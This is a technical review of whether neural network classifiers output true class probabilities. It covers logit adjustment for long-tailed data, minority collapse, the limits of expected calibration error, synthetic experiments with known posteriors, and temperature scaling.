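Researchers who work on images often care about a different target. In a collection of animal photographs, the number of pictures of each species may reflect only how often people photograph it. Researchers therefore use balanced error, the average of the error rates for each class. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, start from the rule that minimizes balanced error, which is to choose the class with the largest $\eta_i/\pi_i$. This means subtracting $\log \pi_i$ from each logit $z_i$ and choosing the class with the largest result.

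For the clinic with 80% moles, 5% melanomas and 15% keratoses, the 70/20/10 lesion's probabilities become about 16/72/12, and the predicted class changes to melanoma. That is the right prediction for balanced error, but the chance that the clinic's patient has a melanoma is still 20%.

The adjustment can also be made during training, by adding $\log \pi_i$ to the logits inside the cross-entropy loss and leaving it out at prediction time. The loss is then ordinary cross-entropy on $z_i + \log \pi_i$, so at the minimum the softmax of that sum is the true posterior, while the softmax of $z_i$ alone is the balanced posterior. Adding $\log \pi_i$ back at prediction time recovers the true posterior. Weighting the loss for each class by $1/\pi_i$ also gives the balanced posterior at the minimum.

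Menon and colleagues tested both versions on photographs with long-tailed class frequencies, meaning a few common classes and many rare ones. In their versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the largest class had 100 times as many training images as the smallest. The table gives the balanced error in percent:

| Training set | Standard cross-entropy | Adjusted after training | Adjusted after training, best strength | Adjusted loss |
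|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.16 | 22.60 | 19.08 | 22.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.64 | 58.24 | 57.90 | 56.11 |
| ImageNet | 53.11 | 49.66 | 49.56 | 48.89 |
| iNaturalist (species) | 38.66 | 33.98 | 33.80 | 33.64 |

The strength is a factor that multiplies $\log \pi_i$. If the outputs equalled the posterior, a factor of 1 would be optimal, and any gain from tuning it would be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, tuning reduced error by another 3.5 points, which is evidence that those outputs were far from the posterior. Menon and colleagues attribute the benefit to poor calibration. The near-zero gains on the two largest datasets don't show that the outputs there matched the posterior, because balanced error depends only on which class is ranked first.

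*Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the label frequencies in the adjustment with the network's average prediction. If a network outputs the true posterior, its average prediction over the training distribution equals the class frequencies, so the replacement corrects for the frequencies the network has actually learned. Applied to published methods for long-tailed data, it raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 points on ImageNet and 0.4 to 1.7 on iNaturalist. Many of those methods change the loss or the sampling, so some mismatch between their average predictions and the label frequencies was to be expected.

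Applying two corrections for class imbalance at once favors rare classes too much, because it divides by the class frequencies twice. In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), networks trained on long-tailed CIFAR-100 reached 47.2% accuracy with logit adjustment, 45.8% with class-balanced sampling and 45.0% with both. Compared with logit adjustment alone, the combination raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on the most common classes from 62.4% to 48.7%.

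### Too few examples of the rare class

Logit adjustment removes the advantage that common classes get from their frequency, but accuracy was still 62.4% on common classes and 26.1% on rare ones. The benchmark's designers set the class sizes artificially, so there is little reason to think that the rare classes are inherently harder to recognise. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from having few examples of the rare classes. With an imbalance ratio of 100, the rarest CIFAR-100 class has five training images.

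If a class has only five training photographs, a large network can memorise them and give each a probability near 1, but new photographs of the class may look different. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) identifies this as a weakness in the argument for logit adjustment, which requires the inputs within each class to have the same distribution in training and in use. Even if that distribution is unchanged, a few examples represent it badly, and test images of rare classes stay widely scattered in the network's feature space. Logit adjustment cannot correct this because it only adds a constant to each class's logit.

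Small models have a milder problem. In 2001 the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng warned that logistic regression can underestimate the probability of rare events. The simplest case is a model with one constant, which sets the log-odds from the observed frequency. If a sample should contain five events, observing three lowers the estimated log-odds by 0.51, while observing seven raises them by only 0.34. The errors don't balance, and for $n$ examples and a true probability $\eta$ the average error in the log-odds is approximately

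$$\frac{\eta - \tfrac12}{n\,\eta(1-\eta)}$$

For a 1% event, this bias is −0.10 with 500 examples and −0.02 with 2,500. The typical random error in the same estimates is much larger, about 0.45 and 0.20. The number of events controls both because $n\eta$ appears in the denominator. The bias and random error are therefore about the same with 100,000 examples and five events as with 500 examples and five events.

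Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found near-zero intercepts without resampling, which is consistent with this. Their smallest simulations had about 25 events on average. In such samples, logistic regression can still be wrong for particular patients, because general small-sample overconfidence adds to the bias.

### Minority collapse

In deep networks, severe imbalance can make the last layer unable to distinguish between rare classes. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, predicted this from a simplified model before they observed it. The model keeps only the last layer, with a weight vector $w_k$ for each class, and treats the feature vector $h$ of each training image as a free variable. The logit for class $k$ is $w_k \cdot h$. Limits on the average size of the weights and features replace weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights.

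With equal class sizes, the best solution spreads the class vectors as far apart as possible, with equal angles between them. If the common classes have $R$ times as many images as the rare ones, nearly all of the loss comes from images of common classes as $R$ grows. For such an image, the rare classes affect the loss only through the sum of $e^{w_k \cdot h}$ over those classes, and a smaller sum gives a lower loss. Because the exponential function is convex, replacing every rare class's vector with their average never increases this sum. The replacement also never increases the total squared size of the vectors. In the limit, the solution therefore gives all rare classes the same vector.

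Fang and colleagues proved that the rare classes' vectors converge as $R$ goes to infinity, and found numerically that the vectors already become parallel at a finite threshold. They then trained VGG and ResNet networks on unbalanced subsets of standard image datasets. In one experiment they kept 5,000 images for each of seven CIFAR-10 classes and reduced the number for the other three. The simplified model predicted the imbalance at which the three vectors lined up well, and with stronger weight decay they lined up at a lower imbalance.

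If three classes have identical vectors and no other class-specific terms, they get identical logits for every image, so none of them can receive a probability above one third, even for a photograph that obviously belongs to one of them. The true probability of that class given the photograph may be close to 1, so the class's rarity doesn't justify the network's error. Logit adjustment doesn't separate the rare classes if they are equally rare, because it adds the same constant to each.

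Oversampling can help here, although it harms risk estimates. In the simplified model, repeating the rare examples until the classes are equal in size restores the evenly spread solution. Fang and colleagues found that oversampling improved trained networks' accuracy on rare classes, but the highest rate they tried, 1,000, was never the best. The copies contain no new information about the class. After oversampling, the outputs need the prior-shift correction before they can be read as probabilities.

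### How a low calibration error hides errors on rare classes

Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin by its number of predictions, so a rare class contributes little to it. For example, suppose a network gives 9,900 of 10,000 patients exactly the right risk and gives the other 100 a risk of 0.9, although only half of them are ill. Those 100 are the only patients it flags as high-risk, and it overstates their risk by 0.4, yet the ECE is only $0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.004$.

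Calibration errors on different classes can also cancel. Long-tailed image benchmarks usually combine an unbalanced training set with a balanced test set, which is a prior shift. Suppose two classes have training frequencies of 90% and 10%, and a network outputs the exact training posterior. On the balanced test set, predictions made with 0.8 confidence are right only 31% of the time for the common class and 97% of the time for the rare class. If three quarters of the predictions in the 0.8 confidence bin are for the rare class, the bin's average accuracy is about 0.8 and its measured error is close to zero. A high ECE on such a test set is also hard to interpret, because it may come from the change in frequencies and not from any failure of training.

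The long-tailed image studies above report accuracy or balanced error, neither of which measures whether the predicted probabilities for a rare class are correct. Classwise calibration error, averaged over all test images, only partly solves this. If a class makes up a thousandth of the data, most images correctly get a probability near zero for it, and those easy cases dominate the average. Images that get a substantial probability for the class are more informative, but there are usually too few of them to measure precisely how often they belong to it.

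A calibration check has to group patients by predicted risk, because grouping them by true class is misleading. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues criticise an earlier study that reported better probabilities after undersampling because the squared error had fallen among patients with the event. Among those patients, any increase in predicted risk lowers the squared error, even when the prediction was already correct. If everyone's true risk is 0.1, the correct output of 0.1 has a squared error of 0.81 among patients with the event, and an output of 0.5 has only 0.25. Over all patients, the mean squared errors are 0.09 and 0.25.

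## Experiments in which the true posterior is known

Nobody knows the true class posterior for real photographs or patients, so researchers using such data can compare a network's outputs only with observed frequencies. To measure posterior error directly, they need data whose distribution they chose or can compute.

### Simulations with a single input

Richard and Lippmann trained three kinds of network on artificial data in which the input was one number and the exact posterior could be calculated with Bayes' rule. In a three-class problem, each class had a Gaussian distribution with the same width and a different centre. In a two-class problem, each class was an equal mixture of two Gaussians, centred at −4 and 2 for class 1 and at −2 and 4 for class 2. As the input increases, the posterior for class 1 falls below one half, rises above it and falls again, so a network cannot match it with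 one smooth step.

The main network had one hidden layer of 24 units and was trained on 4,000 examples per class. Its outputs were close to the true posterior where inputs were common and less accurate where inputs were rare under every class. Errors on rare inputs add almost nothing to the average loss, so training barely corrects them. The other two networks did worse on these inputs. A polynomial network gave erratic outputs, and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near their centres, gave outputs close to zero whatever the posterior was.

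The networks' outputs fit the true posteriors less well when Richard and Lippmann cut the data to 3,000 and then 1,000 examples per class, and also when they cut the hidden layer to 12 and then 4 units. Most of these runs used squared error, and cross-entropy gave similar accuracy. Every loss needed a carefully chosen step size, because small changes made the estimates noticeably worse. Richard and Lippmann plotted the results without giving error figures, so the plots show where the fit failed but not by how much.

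The set-up favoured the claim. The three-class network had roughly 120 weights and 12,000 training examples, so it could not memorise the labels, and it saw each example only once.

### Images with a computable posterior

Images have thousands of input features, and nobody can write down their distribution by hand. A normalising flow offers a substitute. It is a generative model built from an invertible function $f$, which turns an image into a point of Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions. Running the function backwards on random noise produces a new image. Because the function is invertible, the model also gives an exact density for any image:

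$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p_Z\big(f_y(x)\big) + \log \big|\det J_{f_y}(x)\big|$$

Here $p_Z$ is the Gaussian density, $f_y$ is the function for class $y$, and the last term accounts for how much the function stretches or squeezes space around $x$. The class densities and the chosen class frequencies fully specify the distribution of the generated images, so Bayes' rule gives the posterior for each one. The images look roughly like the photographs used to train the flow.

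Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, used flows to compute the Bayes error. They gave every class the same function $f$ and a Gaussian of the same shape but with a different centre. The stretching term is equal for every class and cancels in Bayes' rule, so the Bayes error for the images equals the Bayes error for the Gaussians. For two equally common classes whose centres are $D$ standard deviations apart, that error is $1 - \Phi(D/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $D = 2$ it is 16%. Doubling the width of the Gaussians halves $D$ and raises the error to 31%, so one flow can produce datasets of almost any difficulty.

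One experiment used generated versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), with standard image networks trained on 60,000 examples of each. The networks' error rates came close to the Bayes error on the easier versions, but a clear gap remained on the harder ones. The experiment tested only the predicted classes, and as the earlier sections showed, a network can reach the Bayes error with badly wrong probabilities.

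The flow that Theisen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has a Bayes error of 2.5%, but the best classifier of the time misclassified only 0.3% of the real test photographs. No classifier can beat the Bayes error, so the flow's distribution must differ substantially from the real one. They suspect that 50,000 photographs are too few to train a good flow.

### Posterior error on generated animal photographs

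Khorasani and colleagues took the step from error rates to probabilities. They trained a newer kind of flow on AFHQ, a collection of about 15,000 photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, with a separate flow for each class. The Bayes classifier is right on 99.77% of the generated images, and the irreducible loss is 0.012 nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms). They then trained classifiers on up to 40,000 generated images and measured the average KL divergence from the posterior to the output:

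| Network | 100 images | 1,000 images | 5,000 images | 10,000 images | 40,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| ViT-B | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

The posterior error of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, fell sixfold, while that of ViT-B, a vision transformer, hardly changed. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and must learn from data how neighbouring patches relate. Khorasani and colleagues attribute ViT-B's lack of improvement to the absence of pretraining on other images, which vision transformers usually need.

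Even the ResNet's remaining error of 0.026 is more than twice the irreducible loss. It is about as large as the divergence between a true probability of 0.99 and an output of 0.95 in a two-class problem. Five architectures trained on 50,000 generated images misclassified 2.0% to 3.0% of new ones, roughly ten times the Bayes error of 0.23%. Khorasani and colleagues say that longer training closes the gap.

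The paper's figures are inconsistent, so it is unclear how quickly more data would reduce the posterior error. In the power law it reports, the error shrinks like $N^{-\alpha}$ for $N$ training images. The ResNet-18 row of the table implies an $\alpha$ of about 0.30, so halving the error takes ten times as many images. For the larger ResNet-50, the fitted exponent is 0.039. At that rate the error would fall by only a fifth between 100 and 40,000 images, and halving it would take about 50 million times as many. The paper does not explain why the exponents of two such closely related networks differ eightfold. For the transformer, the exponent implied by the table (0.02) is closer to the fitted one (0.032).

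The fitted exponents were even lower on generated ImageNet images of 64 by 64 pixels, where the irreducible loss is 0.10 and the Bayes error is 4.0%. They ranged from 0.003 to 0.027 for four of the five architectures, and the fifth, MobileNet, did not improve steadily. The largest training set of these images had 45,000, or 45 for each of the 1,000 classes.

Khorasani and colleagues also argue that networks keep learning after the total loss has levelled off, because the irreducible part dominates it. The table doesn't support this for the ResNet, whose posterior error makes up two thirds of the total loss at 40,000 images. The irreducible part is constant, so the total falls by exactly as much as the posterior error does.

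A more serious problem is that the target may be wrong. An appendix mentions a "smoothing temperature" of 500 for the three animal classes, compared with 1 for ImageNet. This presumably means dividing the log-densities by 500 before applying Bayes' rule. An AFHQ image contains 196,608 numbers, so the log-densities of two classes can easily differ by 1,000. That difference gives odds of $e^{1000}$ to 1 without smoothing and about 7 to 1 with it. The smoothed probabilities are the true posterior only if the labels were drawn from them. If each label is the class whose flow produced the image, the true posterior is much closer to 0 or 1, and the table measures distance from the wrong target. The paper's figure for the information that an image carries about its class (1.577 bits out of a possible 1.585) also implies an irreducible loss near 0.005, half the stated value.

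### Training on the posterior and changing the class frequencies

The posterior from a flow can be used as a training label. Khorasani and colleagues compared networks trained on these soft labels and on one-hot labels, using 100 to 5,000 images. Soft labels gave higher accuracy at four of the five training-set sizes, by up to about one percentage point. The networks trained on soft labels had an ECE of 0.018.

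They call this calibration near-perfect, but the data make a low ECE easy to reach. A network that was always fully confident and right on 97% of images would have an ECE of only 0.03. The one-hot labels in this comparison were also each image's most probable class, not random draws from the posterior. Expected cross-entropy on such labels is lowest when the outputs are 0 and 1, so minimizing it does not lead a network to the posterior. The comparison shows that soft labels carry useful information, but it doesn't test whether sampled labels are enough to recover the posterior.

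In another test they varied the class frequencies in the training data from equal to 70/20/10 and measured accuracy on a balanced test set. Accuracy fell only from 97.67% to 97.38%, because the 70/20/10 split multiplies the odds between the most and least common classes by 7, and few of these images are ambiguous enough for that to change the predicted class. They reported only accuracy, although the probabilities for the ambiguous images should have changed a great deal.

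Adding strong random noise to the training images did far more damage. Accuracy on clean images fell to about 77%, with large differences between runs. Khorasani and colleagues describe the two changes as comparable in size by KL divergence, but their measure uses only class frequencies and is close to zero for any amount of noise, so it can't support that comparison.

### Human judgements as a stand-in for the posterior

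Another approach is to keep real inputs and ask many people to label each one. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. ChaosNLI has 100 judgements for each of its sentence pairs on whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If 70 of 100 people choose "follows", 0.7 is an estimate of the probability that a random person would choose it, with a typical sampling error of 0.05.

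That probability is the posterior only if each training label comes from one random person of the same kind. Many datasets use majority votes instead. If each annotator says "follows" with probability 0.6 and "neither" with probability 0.4, a majority of five says "follows" 68% of the time. A network that minimizes the population loss on majority labels would output 0.68 and look overconfident compared with the annotators' 0.6.

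Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured the squared distance between network outputs and human label distributions. He used temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one number, and fitted that number once to one-hot validation labels and once to the human distributions for half of the test inputs. He evaluated both fits on the other half. The table shows some of the results. ChaosNLI-S and ChaosNLI-M draw on two collections of sentence pairs, and DistilBERT and BERT-large are language models with about 66 million and 340 million weights.

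| Network | Test data | Accuracy | Squared distance, one-hot fit | Squared distance, human fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10H | 88.6% | 0.139 | 0.136 |
| DistilBERT | ChaosNLI-S | 74.8% | 0.184 | 0.140 |
| BERT-large | ChaosNLI-S | 53.4% | 0.318 | 0.265 |
| DistilBERT | ChaosNLI-M | 50.1% | 0.302 | 0.169 |
| BERT-large | ChaosNLI-M | 52.3% | 0.232 | 0.158 |

Dogah focuses on the difference between the last two columns, which was positive for all nine combinations of network and dataset. It averaged 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for sentence pairs. A positive difference is expected because the human fit minimises the quantity he measures, so only its size is informative. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, left similar differences.

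The last column matters more for the claim about posteriors. Even with the best single temperature, the outputs were far from the human distributions. A squared distance of 0.14 is slightly more than the 0.123 between the lesion's 70/20/10 and an output of 98/1/1. For the photographs, a better temperature removes only about 2% of the distance. The ResNet misclassified about one photograph in nine, so much of the remaining distance presumably comes from images that it confused and people did not.

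Part of the difference on sentence pairs may also come from a change in the inputs, because ChaosNLI consists of examples with substantial ambiguity and the one-hot temperature was fit on a separate validation set. If the two fits differed only in their labels, the one-hot fit should have had the lower ECE against majority labels, since it used majority-style labels. The human fit had the lower ECE in five of the six language results, so the one-hot temperature was probably wrong for these sentences under either kind of label. For DistilBERT on ChaosNLI-M, for example, the human fit lowered the ECE against majority labels from 0.24 to 0.04. All of these networks were also small by current standards, and on ChaosNLI-M they were right only about half the time.

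### Sequence tasks with an exact posterior

The closest matches to a known posterior come from small networks trained on artificial sequence tasks. Agarwal and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences for which they could calculate the true posterior at every step.

In the bijection task, each sequence reveals a random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, one pair at a time. Once a network has seen $k-1$ pairs, the answer for a new input is equally likely to be any of the $21-k$ outputs that have not appeared. The entropy of the posterior is therefore $\log_2(21-k)$ bits, which falls from 4.3 bits at the first pair to 1 bit when two outputs are left. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible mappings and every training sequence uses a new one, so memorising mappings does not help.

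In the hidden Markov task, an unseen process moves at random between five states and emits one of five symbols at each step. Each sequence begins with its own randomly drawn movement and emission probabilities. The network has to keep track of how probable each state is. Bayes' rule updates these probabilities first for the possible move and then for the new symbol. Suppose there are only two states, A and B, A has a probability of 0.8, and the process stays where it is 90% of the time. After one step, A has a probability of $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. If the next symbol is twice as likely in A as in B, the probability of A rises to $1.48/(1.48 + 0.26) = 0.85$.

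Agarwal and colleagues measured the average absolute difference between the entropy of the network's output and the entropy of the posterior. They compared four architectures of roughly similar size:

| Architecture | Bijection (bits) | Hidden Markov (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 |

Mamba and the LSTM read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running summary of it. An MLP passes the entire sequence through fully connected layers, with no built-in way to compare one position with another. The MLP was trained with the same loss as the transformer, also on fresh data, and had nearly as many weights, but its outputs were far from the posterior on both tasks. The experiment does not show whether an MLP of this size cannot represent the posterior or gradient descent fails to find the right weights.

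Training details mattered too. A transformer tuned for the hidden Markov task had an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times lower than that of the transformer in the table, though the two had almost the same number of weights. On sequences 2.5 times as long as those in training, the tuned network's error rose to 0.029 bits, while the MLP's stayed near 0.4 bits.

Entropy is an incomplete check, because 70/20/10 and 10/20/70 have the same entropy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also report the KL divergence and the total variation distance, which is half the total absolute difference between two lists of probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation can't exceed the square root of half the KL divergence, and the same limit holds for averages:

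| Task | Reported KL (nats) | Largest total variation this allows | Reported total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bijection, new inputs | 0.00082 | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| Hidden Markov | 0.00011 | 0.0074 | 0.018 |

Both reported distances are impossible given the reported divergences. If the distances were sums of absolute differences that had not been halved, the bijection figures would be consistent, but the hidden Markov figures still would not. At least one number in the hidden Markov row must be wrong, or the two must come from different samples. Even if the larger distances are correct, the outputs differ from the posterior by only two or three percentage points in total variation. The posterior error is therefore small despite the inconsistency, but the exact KL divergences are unreliable.

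In another task, the unknown was continuous. The network received six noisy points from a random linear function of three variables and predicted the value at a seventh. The KL divergence from the exact posterior was 0.034 nats for the transformer and 0.22 for the MLP. Even the transformer did much worse here than on the symbol tasks.

Prior-fitted networks apply the same method to practical prediction. Their developers choose a distribution over prediction problems, generate artificial datasets from it, and train a transformer to predict new labels from the examples in a dataset. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) note in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* that this earlier work evaluates the networks by how accurately they predict, while their own experiments compare a network's outputs with an exact posterior.

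### Why fresh data favours the claim

In the sequence tasks the network never sees the same training sequence twice, and this removes one of the five conditions from the list of things that can go wrong. At each step the new batch is independent of the current weights $w$, so the average gradient is the gradient of the population loss $L$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{gradient on a fresh batch}\big] = \nabla L(w)$$

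With a fixed training set, the gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient only on the first pass. On later passes the weights already depend on the examples, and in a large network, reducing the training loss pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1. If every batch is newly sampled, the new examples keep correcting an overconfident network, and the loss on each batch, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the population loss.

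In *Deep Probability Estimation*, Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2021) used photographs of faces and invented a disease whose probability depends on a person's age. They drew a label of "ill" or "healthy" for each face at random from that probability. When they redrew the labels before every pass through the photographs, the trained network's outputs were well calibrated and close to the true probabilities. When they drew the labels only once, the network eventually memorised them and its outputs collapsed to 0 or 1. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss prevented most of this collapse.

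The two procedures differed only in their labels, so reusing the labels caused the collapse, not the loss, the architecture or the photographs. Drawing fresh labels changes the training data less than drawing fresh inputs would, because the network still sees the same faces on every pass. Liu and colleagues also proved that logistic regression with Gaussian features shows the same early improvement and later collapse once the ratio of features to examples exceeds a threshold. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' results on early stopping.

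Because Liu and colleagues knew the true probabilities for the faces, they could also test the usual measures. Across the methods they compared, squared error against the observed labels closely tracked squared error against the true probabilities. ECE and other calibration measures did not, as one would expect, because they leave out the grouping loss.

Developers usually train a network by passing many times over a fixed dataset. Richard and Lippmann's single-pass training in 1991, and the experiments with redrawn labels and artificial sequences, are all closer to the theorem's assumption of unlimited data. Their success shows that cross-entropy training can reach the true posterior, but it is weaker evidence that a network trained for hundreds of passes on 50,000 photographs will do so.

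### Failures with unlimited data

Training on fresh data does not guarantee that a network outputs the posterior, as the MLP experiments showed. Dalal and colleagues found clearer examples of this with transformers that had to infer which kind of rule each sequence followed. Each sequence maps 16 numbers to 16 outputs. In half of the sequences the mapping is an arbitrary one-to-one function, and in the other half it is a rotation, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps around after 15.

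The first pair is equally likely under both kinds, so the probability of a rotation stays at 0.5. If the second pair fits the same rotation, that probability rises to 15/16, or 0.94, because the match is certain under a rotation and has a 1 in 15 chance otherwise. After a third matching pair it is 210/211, or 0.995. A network that recognises the rotation should then give the correct next output a probability close to 1. One that has learned only to rule out outputs already used would spread its probability evenly over the remaining 13 and give the correct one 0.08.

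Every batch contained newly generated sequences, and the loss was cross-entropy throughout. In some runs the network saw the actual numbers, and in others it saw arbitrary symbols whose meanings changed with every sequence, although a key at the start gave their order. Dalal and colleagues also tried pairings, where the mapping swaps symbols two by two, and affine rules, which multiply by one number and add another, wrapping around after 16. The table gives the average entropy error:

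| Rule to recognise | Symbols | Weights | Error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | numbers | 2.8 million | 0.12 |
| Rotation | numbers | 152 million | 0.005 |
| Rotation | new meanings each time | 2.8 million | 1.28 |
| Rotation | new meanings each time | 316 million | 1.17 |
| Pairing | new meanings each time | 2.8 million | 0.009 |
| Affine | numbers | 2.8 million | 1.11 |
| Affine | numbers | 25 million | 1.12 |

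On rotations, the larger network, with 112 times as many weights, removed nearly all of the remaining error when the inputs were numbers, but made almost no difference when they were symbols whose meanings changed between sequences. A network given arbitrary symbols with the same meanings in every sequence had an error of only 0.009 bits, so arbitrary symbols alone did not cause the difficulty. Pairings were easy even when the meanings changed, because checking one only requires detecting that an earlier output has reappeared as an input.

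A separate network learned to decode the key perfectly, but another, trained to decode it and then add, was right only 19% of the time. Dalal and colleagues conclude that gradient descent could learn each step but did not learn to combine them.

On the affine rules, the KL divergence of the outputs from the posterior averaged 0.76 nats, about thirty times the ResNet's posterior error on the generated animals. The data were unlimited and extra weights did not help, so gradient descent probably failed to find suitable weights. Dalal and colleagues describe this as a limit on what their training learned, not a proof that transformers cannot represent the answer. They did not try longer training or a gradual increase in difficulty on the affine rules, though both had helped with rotations.

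The runs also show that a flat loss curve does not prove convergence, because the loss can level off while the network's outputs are still far from the posterior. With numbers as symbols and no gradual increase in difficulty, one network spent 80,000 steps on a plateau, behaving as if every mapping were arbitrary, before it suddenly began to recognise rotations. With changing meanings, another network's entropy error stayed at about 1.28 bits from step 10,000 to step 500,000.

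## How well calibrated networks trained on real data are

On real photographs, medical scans and text, researchers can only compare a network's confidence with how often it is right. Most of them report expected calibration error (ECE) for the predicted class, which can show that the outputs differ from the true class probabilities but not that they match.

### The overconfident networks of 2017

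In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested the much deeper networks in use by then and found most of them overconfident. The last column of the table shows the ECE after temperature scaling (explained in the next part).

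| Network | Data | Training examples | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| DenseNet, 161 layers | ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.055 | 0.019 |
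| ResNet, 152 layers | SVHN (house numbers) | 598,388 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Guo and colleagues found that a ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 grew when they made the network deeper or wider, or when they used less weight decay. Calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well past the amount that gave the best accuracy.

Guo and colleagues' training curves match what the theory of separable data predicts. The test loss of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 reached its lowest point soon after a cut in the learning rate, then rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network learned to classify better "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities".

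The low ECE on house numbers is weak evidence of good calibration. The network misclassified only 2% of the test images, and a network with that error rate would have an ECE of 2% even if it were always fully confident.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also popularised the simplest repair, which works as follows:

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Compute its logits for a held-out set of labelled examples.
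3. Divide every logit by the same number $T$, apply softmax and compute the average cross-entropy on the held-out labels. Find the $T$ that makes this loss lowest.
4. Divide the logits of every new input by that $T$.

A $T$ above 1 softens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class never changes. The search is easy because the loss is a convex function of $1/T$. Where its derivative is zero,

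$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} z_{i,\,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_k p_{ik}\, z_{ik}$$

Here $z_{ik}$ is the logit of class $k$ for example $i$, $y_i$ is the correct class and $p_{ik}$ is the rescaled probability. The left side is the average logit of the correct class, and the right side is what that average would be if the probabilities were right. If the network is overconfident, the right side is too large, and raising $T$ reduces it.

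For the ambiguous lesion, the true probabilities are 70/20/10 and the network outputs 98/1/1. The best temperature for such photographs is about 3, which changes the output to 70/15/15. This reduces the excess loss from 0.594 to 0.017, and the confidence in "mole" now equals the true 70%. The output still assigns equal probabilities to melanoma and keratosis, because no temperature can separate two equal logits.

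Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, so it can't repair every kind of miscalibration, but Guo and colleagues found that it beat more flexible corrections on nearly all their image datasets. Matrix scaling, which replaces the logits with weighted sums of all the logits, has 10,100 adjustable numbers for 100 classes. Fitted on 5,000 held-out images, it raised the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.255. Vector scaling gives each class its own factor, and the fitted factors were nearly equal. The networks were therefore overconfident mostly because their logits were too large by a common factor, as one would expect if training had mainly made their weights too large.

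### Image models since 2021

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families. The best calibrated were Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not use convolutions and had been pretrained on very large labelled datasets. Both families were more accurate than the networks of 2017, and better calibrated with or without temperature scaling.

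Within most families, the larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues asked whether accuracy or calibration matters more to a user who can refer doubtful cases to a person at a fixed cost. They compared a large and a small convolutional network from the same family. The large one had an error rate 8 percentage points lower and an ECE 0.009 higher. Its overall cost was lower at every referral cost they tried, as long as users referred no more than 70% of cases.

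They also found that whether the more accurate networks in one convolutional family had a higher or lower ECE depended on the number of bins, because the upward bias of ECE is larger for less accurate networks. Small differences in ECE between models of different accuracy therefore mean little.

The trend towards better calibration did not last. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six ImageNet models and found that the three newest (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were more accurate than the older ones but had a higher ECE. For example, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer.

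The new models were right more often than their confidence implied, the opposite of the error found in 2017. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 77%. Temperature scaling, here with a $T$ below 1, reduced its ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. The Vision Transformer's ECE fell only from 0.038 to 0.021, so ConvNeXt was better calibrated after this correction. Isotonic regression and a spline fit, which are more flexible, did better than temperature scaling on ImageNet for all six models.

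A user who applies temperature scaling therefore has little reason to prefer the older network. Without temperature scaling, ConvNeXt's softmax outputs are worse probability estimates than the older network's, although ConvNeXt is the better classifier.

### One pass over vast data, or many over little

The leading explanation for these differences concerns how often a network sees each example. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, split the ECE on new data into two parts:

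$$\text{test ECE} \;\le\; \text{training ECE} + |\,\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}\,|$$

The inequality always holds, and it is useful because of two regularities that they observed across ResNets, Vision Transformers, MLP-Mixers and other architectures. First, the training ECE was close to zero at nearly every stage of training, even when the network still made many errors on its training examples. Second, the difference between test and training ECE was no larger than the difference between test and training error. A network that is about as accurate on new data as on its training data should therefore be well calibrated, even if it is inaccurate on both.

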